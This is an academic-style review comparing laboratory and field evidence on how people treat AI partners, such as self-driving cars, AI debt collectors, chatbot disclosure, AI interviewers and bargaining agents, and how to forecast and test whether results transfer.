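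Recordings of ordinary traffic cannot establish whether drivers treat a Waymo differently, because nobody assigned drivers to meet a Waymo or a human-driven car. The recordings also leave out the gaps that drivers turned down. Suppose every driver accepts any gap longer than 6 metres. If one car offers gaps of 7, 8 and 9 metres and another offers gaps of 9, 11 and 13, the median accepted gap is 8 metres for the first car and 11 for the second, although drivers treat both cars alike. The Waymo keeps an unusually long distance from the car ahead, so it probably offered different gaps. The human drivers in the comparison could be up to 75 metres away, perhaps in denser traffic. Nobody knows which drivers noticed that the car behind them was a Waymo.

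One measurement also looks wrong. Alhuraish and colleagues give a median of 12.10 m for the smallest distance to the Waymo car during the whole lane change. This is larger than the median gap at the start, which is impossible if they measured both from bumper to bumper.

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni and colleagues (2022), researchers in the Netherlands, controlled which car each driver met. They had 18 people drive on a closed course with an ordinary car and a supposedly self-driving one, which a hidden person was driving. Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the supposedly self-driving car. They also drove closer to it after reading favourable information about how such cars behave. The experiment supports the idea that people leave these cars less room, but it does not show whether they do so because the cars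 seem safer or because they seem easier to exploit, since a car that brakes reliably is both.

### Keeping a distance

Other evidence suggests that drivers are more cautious around self-driving cars in some situations. *Sharing the Road*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, also used Waymo recordings, partly from the same collection, to study drivers who followed another car on the highway for at least 15 seconds. It compared 229 cases in which the car ahead was a Waymo with 1,246 in which a person was driving it. Below 42 km/h, people followed the Waymo car more closely than they followed a human-driven one. Above 103 km/h they kept further back, and in between there was no significant difference. According to the fitted lines, they were about 1.5 m closer to the Waymo car at 30 km/h and about 1.5 m further from it at 110 km/h. Drivers who overtook a Waymo car also left 0.78 m more room to the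 side, though this comparison includes only 63 events.

These results are compatible with the shorter gaps in front of Waymo cars. A driver who cuts in relies on the Waymo car to brake well, whereas a driver who follows has to cope if it brakes unexpectedly. Someone who thinks the car is quick to brake, sometimes for no obvious reason, would cut in closer and follow further back. But in another analysis of Waymo data, published in 2022 and cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, the same four researchers found that people left shorter time gaps behind self-driving cars. Even the direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on the speed and on which events the researchers select.

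In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operate. The most common response, which 19 people mentioned, was to be more careful around the cars. Seventeen said they let the car go first, and 15 said they slowed down to keep a greater distance. Ten described taking advantage of the cars, for example by cutting them off or stepping into the road to make them stop, and one said it had "gotten really fun to play with them."

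The same person could give several of these answers, and the counts show how many people mentioned a behaviour, not how often they did it. People may also be less willing to admit to bullying a car than to being careful around one. Still, the interviews make it unlikely that people usually exploit the cars. Many did not trust the cars enough to try, whereas Karpus's subjects expected the AI to cooperate and risked only a lower payment. Nordhoff and colleagues also cite an experiment by Reddy and colleagues (2022) in which drivers left a self-driving car the same gap whether or not they could recognise it as one.

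Waymo has also changed how its cars drive. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* report, a product director at the company says it has been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". San Francisco residents told the newspaper about cars that set off before a pedestrian had finished crossing or squeezed past other vehicles. Karpus and colleagues had warned that machines that learn from people might become less cooperative, but in this case the engineers made the change themselves. The director's explanation, that overly passive cars hold up traffic in a busy city, is not evidence that other drivers had been exploiting them.

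Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings that Waymo first released in 2021, so the 7.58 m is probably how much room people left an older version of the car that drove more cautiously. People who have since encountered the more assertive version may leave it more room.

### Debts and promises

A borrower who tells a debt collector "I'll pay today" makes an explicit promise, unlike the second player in a trust game, who can keep all the money without breaking one. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that uses both human and AI callers to pursue late payments. The lender receives the money whoever makes the call, so indifference to a machine's earnings cannot explain any difference in how borrowers respond to the two kinds of caller.

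The company's own rules created two experiments, one of which came from a cutoff in the principal a borrower still owed. Among borrowers who had been late before, AI callers handled cases of 300 yuan (about $42) or less more or less permanently, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day at the latest. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the cutoff shows the effect of the caller. Choi and colleagues checked five characteristics of the loans and borrowers, including age and credit score, and found no jump in any of them.

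In the other experiment, which was deliberate, the company randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time, and it repeated this each month. AI callers handled half of these cases from the second to the fifth day, and then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

The researchers added up what each borrower repaid, giving less weight to later payments, and divided the total by the amount overdue. A gap of 9 percentage points means the AI callers collected 9 yuan less for every 100 yuan overdue.

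| Days past due | Gap when AI callers kept the case | Gap when humans took over on day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 0.8 points |
| 360 | about 5 points | 0.7 points |

The gap on day 2 is smaller at the cutoff because, for the first two days, AI callers also handled about 80% of the debts just above it. In the randomised experiment, the gap reached 12 points on day 5 and fell to 2 points by day 10, after human callers had taken over.

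On the first day of calls, borrowers who answered an AI caller were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who answered a human. Those who promised an AI also broke their promises more often, and were 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a human. Compared with making no promise, promising a human was associated with a 25-point higher chance of paying that day, and promising an AI with a 13-point higher chance. Choi and colleagues conclude that a promise to a machine probably creates a weaker sense of obligation.

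AI callers recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day. This makes the 21-point gap in promises hard to interpret, but it cannot explain why fewer people kept their promises to the AI. People who had agreed to pay the same day should have been more likely to do so than people who had until the next day.

Some of the promises counted as broken were never made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts in which the AI had recorded a promise and found no promise in 16 of them. An error rate of that size would explain only about 3 of the 20 points above. The borrowers who make promises to machines may also differ from those who make them to people, since borrowers choose whether to promise anything.

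A more serious difficulty is that the AI callers were worse at the job. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and sorted whatever the borrower said into seven categories, each with its own scripted replies. The first call a borrower answered was about half a minute shorter with an AI than with a human. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on an AI than on a human in the first ten seconds, which suggests that the voice alone did not put them off and that the conversation went wrong later.

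Human callers also applied more pressure. They made 29% more calls on the first day, and in the cases around the cutoff they called two to four times as often as the AI over the first 25 days. They were also more likely to call a borrower's parents or colleagues. In April 2022 the company stopped all such calls before day 5, and the gap on day 4 fell from 13.3 points to 9.4. The researchers estimate that the longer wait between the AI's calls explains less than 2 of the 9 points on the first day, and that slower follow-up after promises explains perhaps about one more. Most of the gap therefore comes from what happened during the calls, but that could reflect borrowers' attitudes to machines or the AI's poor conversation.

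The company's software upgrades suggest that part of the 12-point gap comes from the callers' skill rather than from borrowers' reactions to a machine. The company randomly assigned cases to each new version or the old one. Both sounded like machines, so a difference in their results measures skill alone. The versions introduced between August and October 2021, which were better at recognising speech, collected 3 points more by day 5, a quarter of the gap. These programs date from about 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. A current language model could answer an excuse that fits none of the seven categories, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how borrowers would respond to one today.

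The AI calls also had a lasting effect. Borrowers who had spoken to an AI for at most four days never quite caught up on the original debt, even after almost a year of calls from people. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss a payment a year later. To test whether any bad start does the same harm, Choi and colleagues looked at borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person. They also paid less at first, but the difference soon disappeared. This suggests that people hold the use of a machine against the company. However, even inexperienced callers collected far more than the AI did, so the researchers cannot rule out that an equally ineffective person would have done as much damage.

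### Telling customers that the caller is a machine

The AI debt collectors sounded like machines, so their employer could not have hidden what they were. When a program can pass for a person, researchers outside the laboratory can vary whether it says it is a program and keep everything else the same. This isolates the effect of people knowing that they are dealing with a program.

Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers of a lender who received a call offering to renew a loan. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as many loans as proficient salespeople and four times as many as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Choi and colleagues add that customers who heard the disclosure rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same program.

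The figure is still widely quoted, but it dates from a time when few people had had a useful conversation with a machine. A customer in 2019 who heard "chatbot" could reasonably expect the call to waste their time. The calls were also highly structured, and most customers decided within about a minute, so the program had little time to correct a bad first impression.

A later experiment found a much smaller effect of disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) randomly varied what a voice chatbot said when it called 11,000 Chinese truck drivers to offer them loads. When the chatbot identified itself as a chatbot at the start of the call, the drivers' response rate fell by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections to its speech raised the response rate by more than 5.6% and the share of drivers who intended to take the job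 by 10.1%. The humanlike speech still helped when the chatbot identified itself.

One experiment measured purchases and the other measured responses to the call, so the drop from 80% to 11% does not show that people have become more tolerant. A truck driver also has more reason to stay on the line, because the call could bring paid work, than a customer who does not need another loan and loses nothing by hanging up.

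There is little evidence of this kind on language models. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) describes a registered trial in which language models answer customers' telephone calls. Some customers hear an extra sentence explaining why the company uses AI, and the trial measures how many hang up or go on to a human agent. This will show whether an explanation softens customers' reaction to AI, but not how large that reaction is, because no customer in the comparison thinks they are talking to a person.

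*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a larger trial comparing a language model with human sales staff. The paper covers 14.8 million visitors, between May and September 2026, to 100 websites that sold things such as furniture, hotel rooms and language courses. On 20 of the sites, visitors randomly saw a chat window with either the company's own staff or Javo, a language model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who wrote to it, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who wrote to a person.

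The trial found nothing like the 80% loss of 2019. The label could still have had an effect, because Javo may have sold better than the staff but lost some customers for being a machine. The agent's skill clearly mattered. On all 100 sites, Tannenbaum also tested a general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, with the same chat window, instructions and disclosure, and Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher. If that ratio also held on the 20 sites with human staff, GPT-5.2 would have converted about 9.3% of the people who wrote to it, well below the human rate, and a researcher who had tested only GPT-5.2 might have reported a machine penalty.

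Counting only visitors who wrote a message can also hide a penalty for using AI. Suppose 1,000 visitors see each window, 100 write to a person and 80 to the AI, and 11% of the writers in both groups buy. The conversion rates are equal, but the human staff make 11 sales and the AI about 9. Only a comparison of everyone who saw the window would reveal that some visitors avoid machines. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

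### Job interviews with an AI

People seem to respond well to AI job interviewers. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Applicants were randomly assigned to a telephone interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI used a language model, identified itself as an AI at the start and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants knew that human recruiters made every hiring decision. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, 53,660 of the 67,056 eligible applications were assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer, and the main results compare these two groups.

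| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applicants who reported gender discrimination in a survey | 5.98% | 3.30% |

Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to remain in it for a month. They accepted offers about as often as the others and were as willing to recommend the company to a friend, though they found the conversation less natural. Given the choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after an AI interview were no less productive.

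Applicants ended 5% of the AI interviews because they did not want to talk to a machine, and another 7% had technical problems. The AI group still received more offers.

The experiment does not contradict the laboratory results on exploitation, because an interview gives people little opportunity to exploit anyone. An applicant who treats the interviewer badly gains nothing and may not get the job. Applicants therefore had a personal interest in cooperating, unlike the borrowers, whom the debt collector asked to give up money.

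It may also have mattered that a human recruiter made the hiring decision, since applicants who talked to the AI were in effect speaking to a person who would review the interview later. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants rejected by an AI thought better of the organisation if a human manager then reviewed the decision. Applicants might respond less favourably to an AI that also chose whom to hire.

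The higher offer rate does not measure how applicants felt about the AI either. The AI's interviews covered more topics and drew out more of the information recruiters look for, and the recruiters gave them higher marks than their own. The 78% who chose the AI are better evidence of attitudes, but people may choose an AI for convenience or because they expect it to be less strict. Applicants who chose it had lower test scores on average, which would fit the second reason. They were also unusually favourable to AI in general, and most expected to benefit from it.

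*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports that 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview on a recruitment platform did not complete it. Recruiters had shortlisted the comparison group from their CVs, so the study does not show how many people would also have skipped an interview with a person. Completing the AI interview was more closely related to how keenly candidates were looking for work than to how well they were likely to perform. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI interview passed the final human interview 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from CVs, though both estimates are imprecise.

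### Agents that trade for people

In all these settings a person deals directly with a machine. People may also let an AI agent deal with other people's agents and see only the result. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of this kind that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 of its employees, who had $100 each to spend. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Agents running on Claude then advertised the goods, haggled in a chat channel and closed deals without checking with anybody. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

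This framed field experiment included a hidden comparison of two AI models. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run counted. In two of the other runs, the company randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

Opus, the stronger model, sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. It also completed about two more deals per person. Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average employee made between two and three sales and about as many purchases, so having the weaker agent cost roughly $14 on those trades alone. Instructions made less difference than the model did, and employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively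 did not get significantly better prices.

The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from each version of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

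With only 28 people, though, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference in rankings to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, and they came out equal because people could not tell how good their deals were. Unlike a player who is offered 40 points out of 100, the owner of a broken bicycle who gets $38 for it has no total to compare it with and does not know that another agent would have got $65.

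The employees were also an unusual group, because they had volunteered, worked for the company that makes the agents, and were spending money the company had given them. Someone selling a car to pay the rent would probably check the price more carefully. The experiment also could not show how people treat an AI agent they are bargaining against, because no human bargained with one. It suggests a different problem outside the laboratory, which is that people cannot punish an unfair deal or dismiss a poor agent if they do not notice that the deal is unfair or the agent is poor.

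### Laboratory predictions and field results

The table sets each laboratory finding beside the closest field evidence, with the other differences that could account for the result.

| Laboratory finding | Field result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| People exploit machines that they expect to cooperate | Drivers left a Waymo car 2 m less room when cutting in, but fewer left it under 5 m (Alhuraish and colleagues) | Nobody assigned drivers to cars; the Waymo car may brake more reliably and offer different gaps |
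| The same | Drivers kept further behind a Waymo car at high speed (Huang and colleagues), and caution was the commonest response in interviews (Nordhoff and colleagues) | Drivers may fear sudden braking; the car's software may have changed; people may not admit to bullying a car |
| People feel less guilt towards machines and less bound to them | Borrowers made fewer promises to AI callers, broke more of them and repaid less (Choi and colleagues) | The AI callers of 2021–22 were less skilled, called less often and set earlier deadlines |
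| People cooperate less when they know that the partner is a machine | Disclosure cut loan sales by about 80% (Luo and colleagues) and truck drivers' responses by about 11% (Xu and colleagues) | The program was the same with and without disclosure, but both were older chatbots, and the outcomes differ |
| The same | A sales agent that identified itself as AI did as well as human staff (Tannenbaum) | The agent may sell better than the staff; the rate leaves out visitors who never wrote; the seller of the agent ran the trial |
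| People will pay to avoid dealing with a machine | 78% of job applicants chose an AI interviewer, and AI interviews led to more offers (Jabarian and Henkel) | Humans made the decisions; the AI gathered more information; applicants had nothing to gain by treating it badly |
| People resent unfair splits and often refuse them | Employees rated deals by a weaker agent as equally fair, though the prices were worse (Anthropic) | The items had no obvious fair price; the group was small and self-selected; agents dealt only with agents |

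## Why results about AI partners may not carry over, and how to test whether they do

When researchers repeat a game against an AI, the partner is usually a different program, and the subjects have had more practice with such programs than the earlier subjects had, whereas an ultimatum game between people still has human partners when it is repeated ten years later. The changes in AI partners and subjects add to the differences between lab and field in scrutiny, stakes and norms that Levitt and List described.

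### A new model is a new treatment

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven companies play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the least cooperative model cooperated 1.5% of the time and the most cooperative 71.5%. Cooperation also changed a lot between successive versions of the same product, rising at some companies and falling at others.

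| Product line | Oldest version | Middle version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

An experiment on how people treat GPT-4o Mini may not predict how they will treat a product built on GPT-5 Mini. In the repeated game that Anwar and Georgalos used, cooperating is worthwhile only if a subject thinks there is at least a 27% chance that the partner will cooperate too. People would soon learn to defect against a partner that cooperates in only one round out of sixteen, even though it is still labeled "AI".

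Affonso mistakenly writes that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That figure is the factor by which cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Between the two Mini models, cooperation fell by a factor of eight, and defection nearly doubled, from 49.7% to 93.7%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so not all of OpenAI's newer models show this drop.

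Average cooperation rates also don't show when a model defects. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. Someone who had played Gemini 3 Pro a few times would learn to defect before it does.

The prompt also affects how an AI partner plays, and the size of the effect depends on the model. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) scores the strategies that models produced under different prompts on a scale from 0 (no cooperation) to 1 (full cooperation). Against a cooperative opponent, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies scored 1.00 under a cooperative prompt and 0.03 under an aggressive one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores were 1.00 and 0.63. A prompt tested on one model therefore may not produce the same behavior in another.

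These figures describe how models play, not how people respond to them. A change of model could leave the identity effect the same if believing that a partner is a machine changes people's responses by the same amount whether the partner is selfish or generous. Hardly any experiment has varied both the label and the model, so nobody knows whether it does.

### People change with practice

People who have never used a chatbot have to guess how one will behave in a game, while daily users have some idea. That experience could make people either more or less cooperative with machines. People who defect because they fear the machine will defect should do so less often after using an agreeable chatbot. But if people defect because they expect the machine to cooperate, as Karpus and colleagues found in the United States, the same experience may make them defect more.

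Norms may also change once many people send AI agents to negotiate for them. Being rude to an agent may count as being rude to its owner, or driving a hard bargain with one may become ordinary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines published in May, ranks familiarity with AI and expertise in the task together as the strongest expected influences on how AI affects people. The guidelines cover trials that give some people access to an AI tool, but the point applies at least as well to people who have an AI as their counterpart.

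A researcher who repeats an old experiment with a new model and new subjects can't tell how much each change affected the result. Having the new subjects play the old model too separates the two effects. In an invented example, the machine penalty was 12 points in 2024 and is 5 points with the current model in 2026. If subjects in 2026 also play the 2024 model and the penalty is 9 points, then the change in people accounts for 3 points of the 7-point drop and the new model for the other 4. This works only while the old model is available. Companies withdraw models, but a laboratory can store a copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, and run it for years.

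### Whom the AI works for, and who deals with it

An AI that haggles over a hotel room does so for the hotel. A laboratory machine whose earnings go to nobody is therefore the wrong stand-in for it, since people share noticeably more when a person receives the money. The human partner in most experiments is also the wrong stand-in for a hotel receptionist, because that partner keeps the money and a receptionist who refuses a discount doesn't. An experiment would match the field more closely if a human employee and an AI both earned money for the same owner. Subjects might still react to the owner's decision to use a machine, for example because they think the owner is saving on wages. The estimate should include that reaction, because real guests can have it too.

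People outside the laboratory can also often avoid the machine. Suppose 40% of a hotel's callers dislike machines and book 20 percentage points less often when they have to deal with one, while the rest do not care. If the hotel assigns callers at random to the AI or a person and does not let them switch, the AI lowers the booking rate by 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points. If callers can press a key to reach a person, and everyone who dislikes machines does so, those who stay with the AI book as often as they would with a person. The hotel's records would then make it look as if guests had accepted the AI, because those who disliked it had switched to the staff.

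The guidelines' remedy is to compare everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to a person, regardless of what they did next. This measures the effect of assigning people to an AI, whereas a laboratory experiment in which participants can't leave the conversation measures the effect of talking to one. A forecaster has to specify which effect they are forecasting.

Many people also never learn that they are dealing with a machine. In an experiment in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Of those with a human partner, 84% thought the partner was human, compared with 12% of those paired with GPT-5 under an ordinary prompt. The share for GPT-5 rose to 59% with a prompt to use short descriptions and analogies and to shorten its messages as the game went on.

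Suppose that in a bargaining game, believing the partner is a machine cuts cooperation by 10 points. Under the ordinary prompt, 88% of people with an AI partner would believe this, compared with 16% of people with a human partner, so cooperation with the AI would be 0.72 × 10 = 7.2 points lower. Under the humanlike prompt, it would be only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points lower, even though attitudes to machines were the same. This calculation treats belief as all or nothing, but people who are unsure may not behave like an average of those who believe and those who don't.

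### Adjusting for a different population

Some of these differences are differences in who takes part, and a researcher can correct for those by reweighting. The researcher estimates the penalty separately in each group of subjects, then averages the estimates using each group's share of the field population instead of its share of the laboratory sample:

field penalty = Σ (share of group g in the field × penalty in group g).

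The numbers below are invented. Half the people the laboratory recruited rarely use AI and half use it often, but only 30% of the company's customers rarely use it.

| Group | Penalty in the laboratory | Share of the laboratory sample | Share of the field population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely use AI | 15 points | 50% | 30% |
| Often use AI | 0 points | 50% | 70% |
| **Average penalty** | | **7.5 points** | **4.5 points** |

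The forecast for the field is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 0 = 4.5 points. To make this forecast, the researcher has to ask participants about their AI use before assigning them partners, because a bad game against a machine could affect their answers.

Reweighting also takes many more subjects than estimating a single average. Suppose about half of the subjects cooperate, and 100 people in each group face each kind of partner, for a total of 400. The 95% confidence interval around the 4.5-point estimate then runs from about −6 to 15, which is too wide to be useful. With ten times as many subjects, it runs from about 1 to 8. The experiments with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 described earlier had 234 and 78 subjects.

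Reweighting assumes that the penalty within each group is the same in the field as in the laboratory, and a changed model breaks that assumption. If the company's new AI is curt, the penalties might become 25 points among people who rarely use AI and 10 among the others, and the true field figure would be 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10 = 14.5 points. Reweighting with the correct shares of 30% and 70% would still give 4.5 points, because the laboratory measured both penalties with a different model.

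A change of setting can also make the forecast wrong. Unlike players in the experiments, callers can hang up, deal with the company again next month, and lose more than a few dollars. If these differences change the penalty within each group, better survey data on the customers will not fix the forecast. People who took up AI early may also have liked machines to begin with, so those who start using it next year may not behave as frequent users do now. The only way to find out whether a forecast holds is to make one and compare it with what customers do.

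### Making a forecast that can fail

A hotel chain might want to know whether guests will accept fewer offers from an AI agent than from its staff. No experiment in the earlier sections made a comparison in a laboratory, forecast how it would turn out in the field, and then repeated it in a field trial. The chain and its researchers could do this by testing the same three versions of the partner in the laboratory and in the field.

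| Partner | What the guest learns about the partner |
|---|---|
| Employee | That it is a person |
| AI agent | Nothing |
| The same AI agent | That it is an AI |

Any difference in results between the two AI versions comes only from disclosure. Comparing the employee with the disclosed AI shows what the chain would gain or lose by switching to the AI. The researchers would not need to lie to anyone, but they should ask guests in the middle group afterwards what they thought the partner was.

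In the laboratory, subjects would bargain over rooms whose value the experimenter sets, and in all three versions the partner's earnings would go to the same named person or business. The human partners would have to come from the same subject pool in the same weeks, because the penalty Anwar and Georgalos found with a borrowed comparison group later vanished. Under the guidelines, the screens should also be identical apart from the AI, so one group could not have 120 seconds to chat and the other 40.

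The laboratory stage also needs several models, each with several prompts. Testing a thousand subjects with one model gives a precise estimate for that model but almost no information about others. If the penalty is 4, 5 and 6 points with three quite different models, researchers can reasonably forecast the penalty for a fourth. If it is −3, 5 and 14, the label "AI" does not predict much by itself, and they should forecast only for the exact model and prompt that the chain will use.

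They then register the forecast before the field trial begins. Under the guidelines, they publish a dated record that specifies one main outcome, the direction and size of the expected effect, and how the mechanism might fail. The chain might predict, for example, that guests will accept offers from the disclosed AI 4.5 points less often than offers from staff.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, the field trial needs roughly 1,900 guests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-percentage-point drop from an acceptance rate of about 50%. At the 0.5% threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI, it needs about 3,300 in each group, though the guidelines allow a looser threshold for registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

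Detecting a drop shows only qualitative transfer. Quantitative transfer is harder to establish because the forecast and the field result both contain sampling error. With 4,000 laboratory subjects and 1,900 guests per group, chance alone could easily make them differ by 4 points. A drop of 1 or 8 points in the field would therefore be compatible with a forecast of 4.5, so the researchers should also state in advance how large a difference would count as failure.

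One of the guidelines requires researchers to tell participants about the AI and obtain their consent, which they cannot do in a natural field experiment. Researchers could ask an ethics board to approve the omission and tell guests afterwards, as the guidelines prescribe for deception. Where the law requires a company to identify its AI, researchers cannot run the undisclosed version, so the trial can no longer separate the effect of the label from the effect of the agent's skill. The guidelines also state that nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better research.

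Software for the laboratory half already exists. Researchers have long used oTree and Empirica to run live games between people, and Deliberate Lab adds group chats that include AI. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that keeps the whole experiment in one file, including the rules for pairing people with a human or an AI, the model, its prompts and the timing of its replies. Another laboratory can run the same file with different subjects or change one line to try a different model. In one study on the platform, 2,234 people recruited online were randomly assigned a human or an AI partner to work with on advertisements.

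A shared file makes it easy to repeat an experiment each time a new model appears, and it lets reviewers read the prompt, which a methods section often only paraphrases. The file does not preserve the model, though, and the sample file in the paper names gpt-5-nano without a dated version. Ju and Aral founded the company that runs the platform, and other laboratories are only beginning to use the platform.

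### Simulated subjects

Even with good software, recruiting thousands of people for every new model is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore use language models in place of human subjects. If this worked, a company could test an agent overnight without recruiting anyone.

There is reasonable evidence that language models can predict the results of experiments on people. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, used them to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe work by Cui and colleagues in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 published experiments. Research by Ashokkumar and colleagues indicates that the models' predictions can remain accurate for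 experiments published after their training ended, so the models have not simply memorised old results.

In the same work by Cui and colleagues, the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among humans. If half of 200 candidate effects were real, the simulation would confirm 81 of the 100 real effects and 83 of the 100 others, so a positive result would barely change the odds that an effect is real. Both figures are upper limits and may come from different models, so a particular model could do better. This is a serious weakness for research on the machine penalty, where the main dispute is often whether a penalty exists. Chen and colleagues also found their predictions weakest for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, and how people treat machines is largely a question of norms.

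Simulated subjects also vary too little. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared eight language models with human data from five economic games. The models could pick the most common human answer well but reproduced the spread of answers poorly. In a field experiment on job choice, the share of human applicants who preferred a flexible job shifted gradually as the pay gap changed, while the language models' preference switched almost all at once.

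The results of Karpus and colleagues show how much harm this can do. Take a simulator that always gives the most common human answer:

| Game and role | Human cooperation with a human and with an AI | Human penalty | Simulated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% and 36% | 13 points | 0 points |
| Chicken | 69% and 56% | 13 points | 0 points |
| Trust game, second player | 75% and 34% | 41 points | 100 points |

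Most people defect in the prisoner's dilemma whoever the partner is, so the simulator would always defect and show no penalty. In the trust game, the majority choice depends on the partner, so the simulated penalty would be more than twice the real one. The simulator would match the typical person in all six cases but still get the size of the penalty wrong in all three games.

Simulated subjects seem to reproduce human behavior especially poorly in games. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 classic experiments on ten models and scored how well the effect sizes agreed with the human ones. The best model scored 0.265, whereas a perfect copy of the human population would score about 0.93 because the original samples are noisy. On a separate measure of whether an effect exists, agreement was lower for strategic games than for social psychology. Many of the models were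 small and cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano, but the larger models in the set did no better.

Some simulations do match human play closely. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, compared the model Llama with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who had played 121 versions of a two-person game. People cooperated 48% of the time and Llama 40%, and their cooperation varied across the games in a similar way. But when the researchers only asked Llama for its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern emerged only after they had it reason in steps and used a second model to discard illogical answers.

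A researcher with no human data is therefore in a difficult position, because the procedure can determine the result. The same 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 played close to the Nash equilibrium in the Barcelona games, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), it played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma under a different prompt and cooperated every time.

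Gao and Raffo's experiment also compared cooperation between two conditions, which is closer to what research on AI partners needs. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when partners changed every round. Among the five models tested, the largest fall was 5 percentage points, and one model's cooperation rose from 28% to 50%. All five models were small, and the simulated opponents in the changing-partner condition had no memory, so stronger models in a closer copy of the experiment might come closer to the human result.

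Theories of where simulations fail are still rough. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models reproduce textbook solutions to famous games from their training data, while people deviate from those solutions because they cannot or do not work them out. This fits the beauty contest, where models tend to choose lower numbers than people, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is to defect. In a comparison that Teo lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

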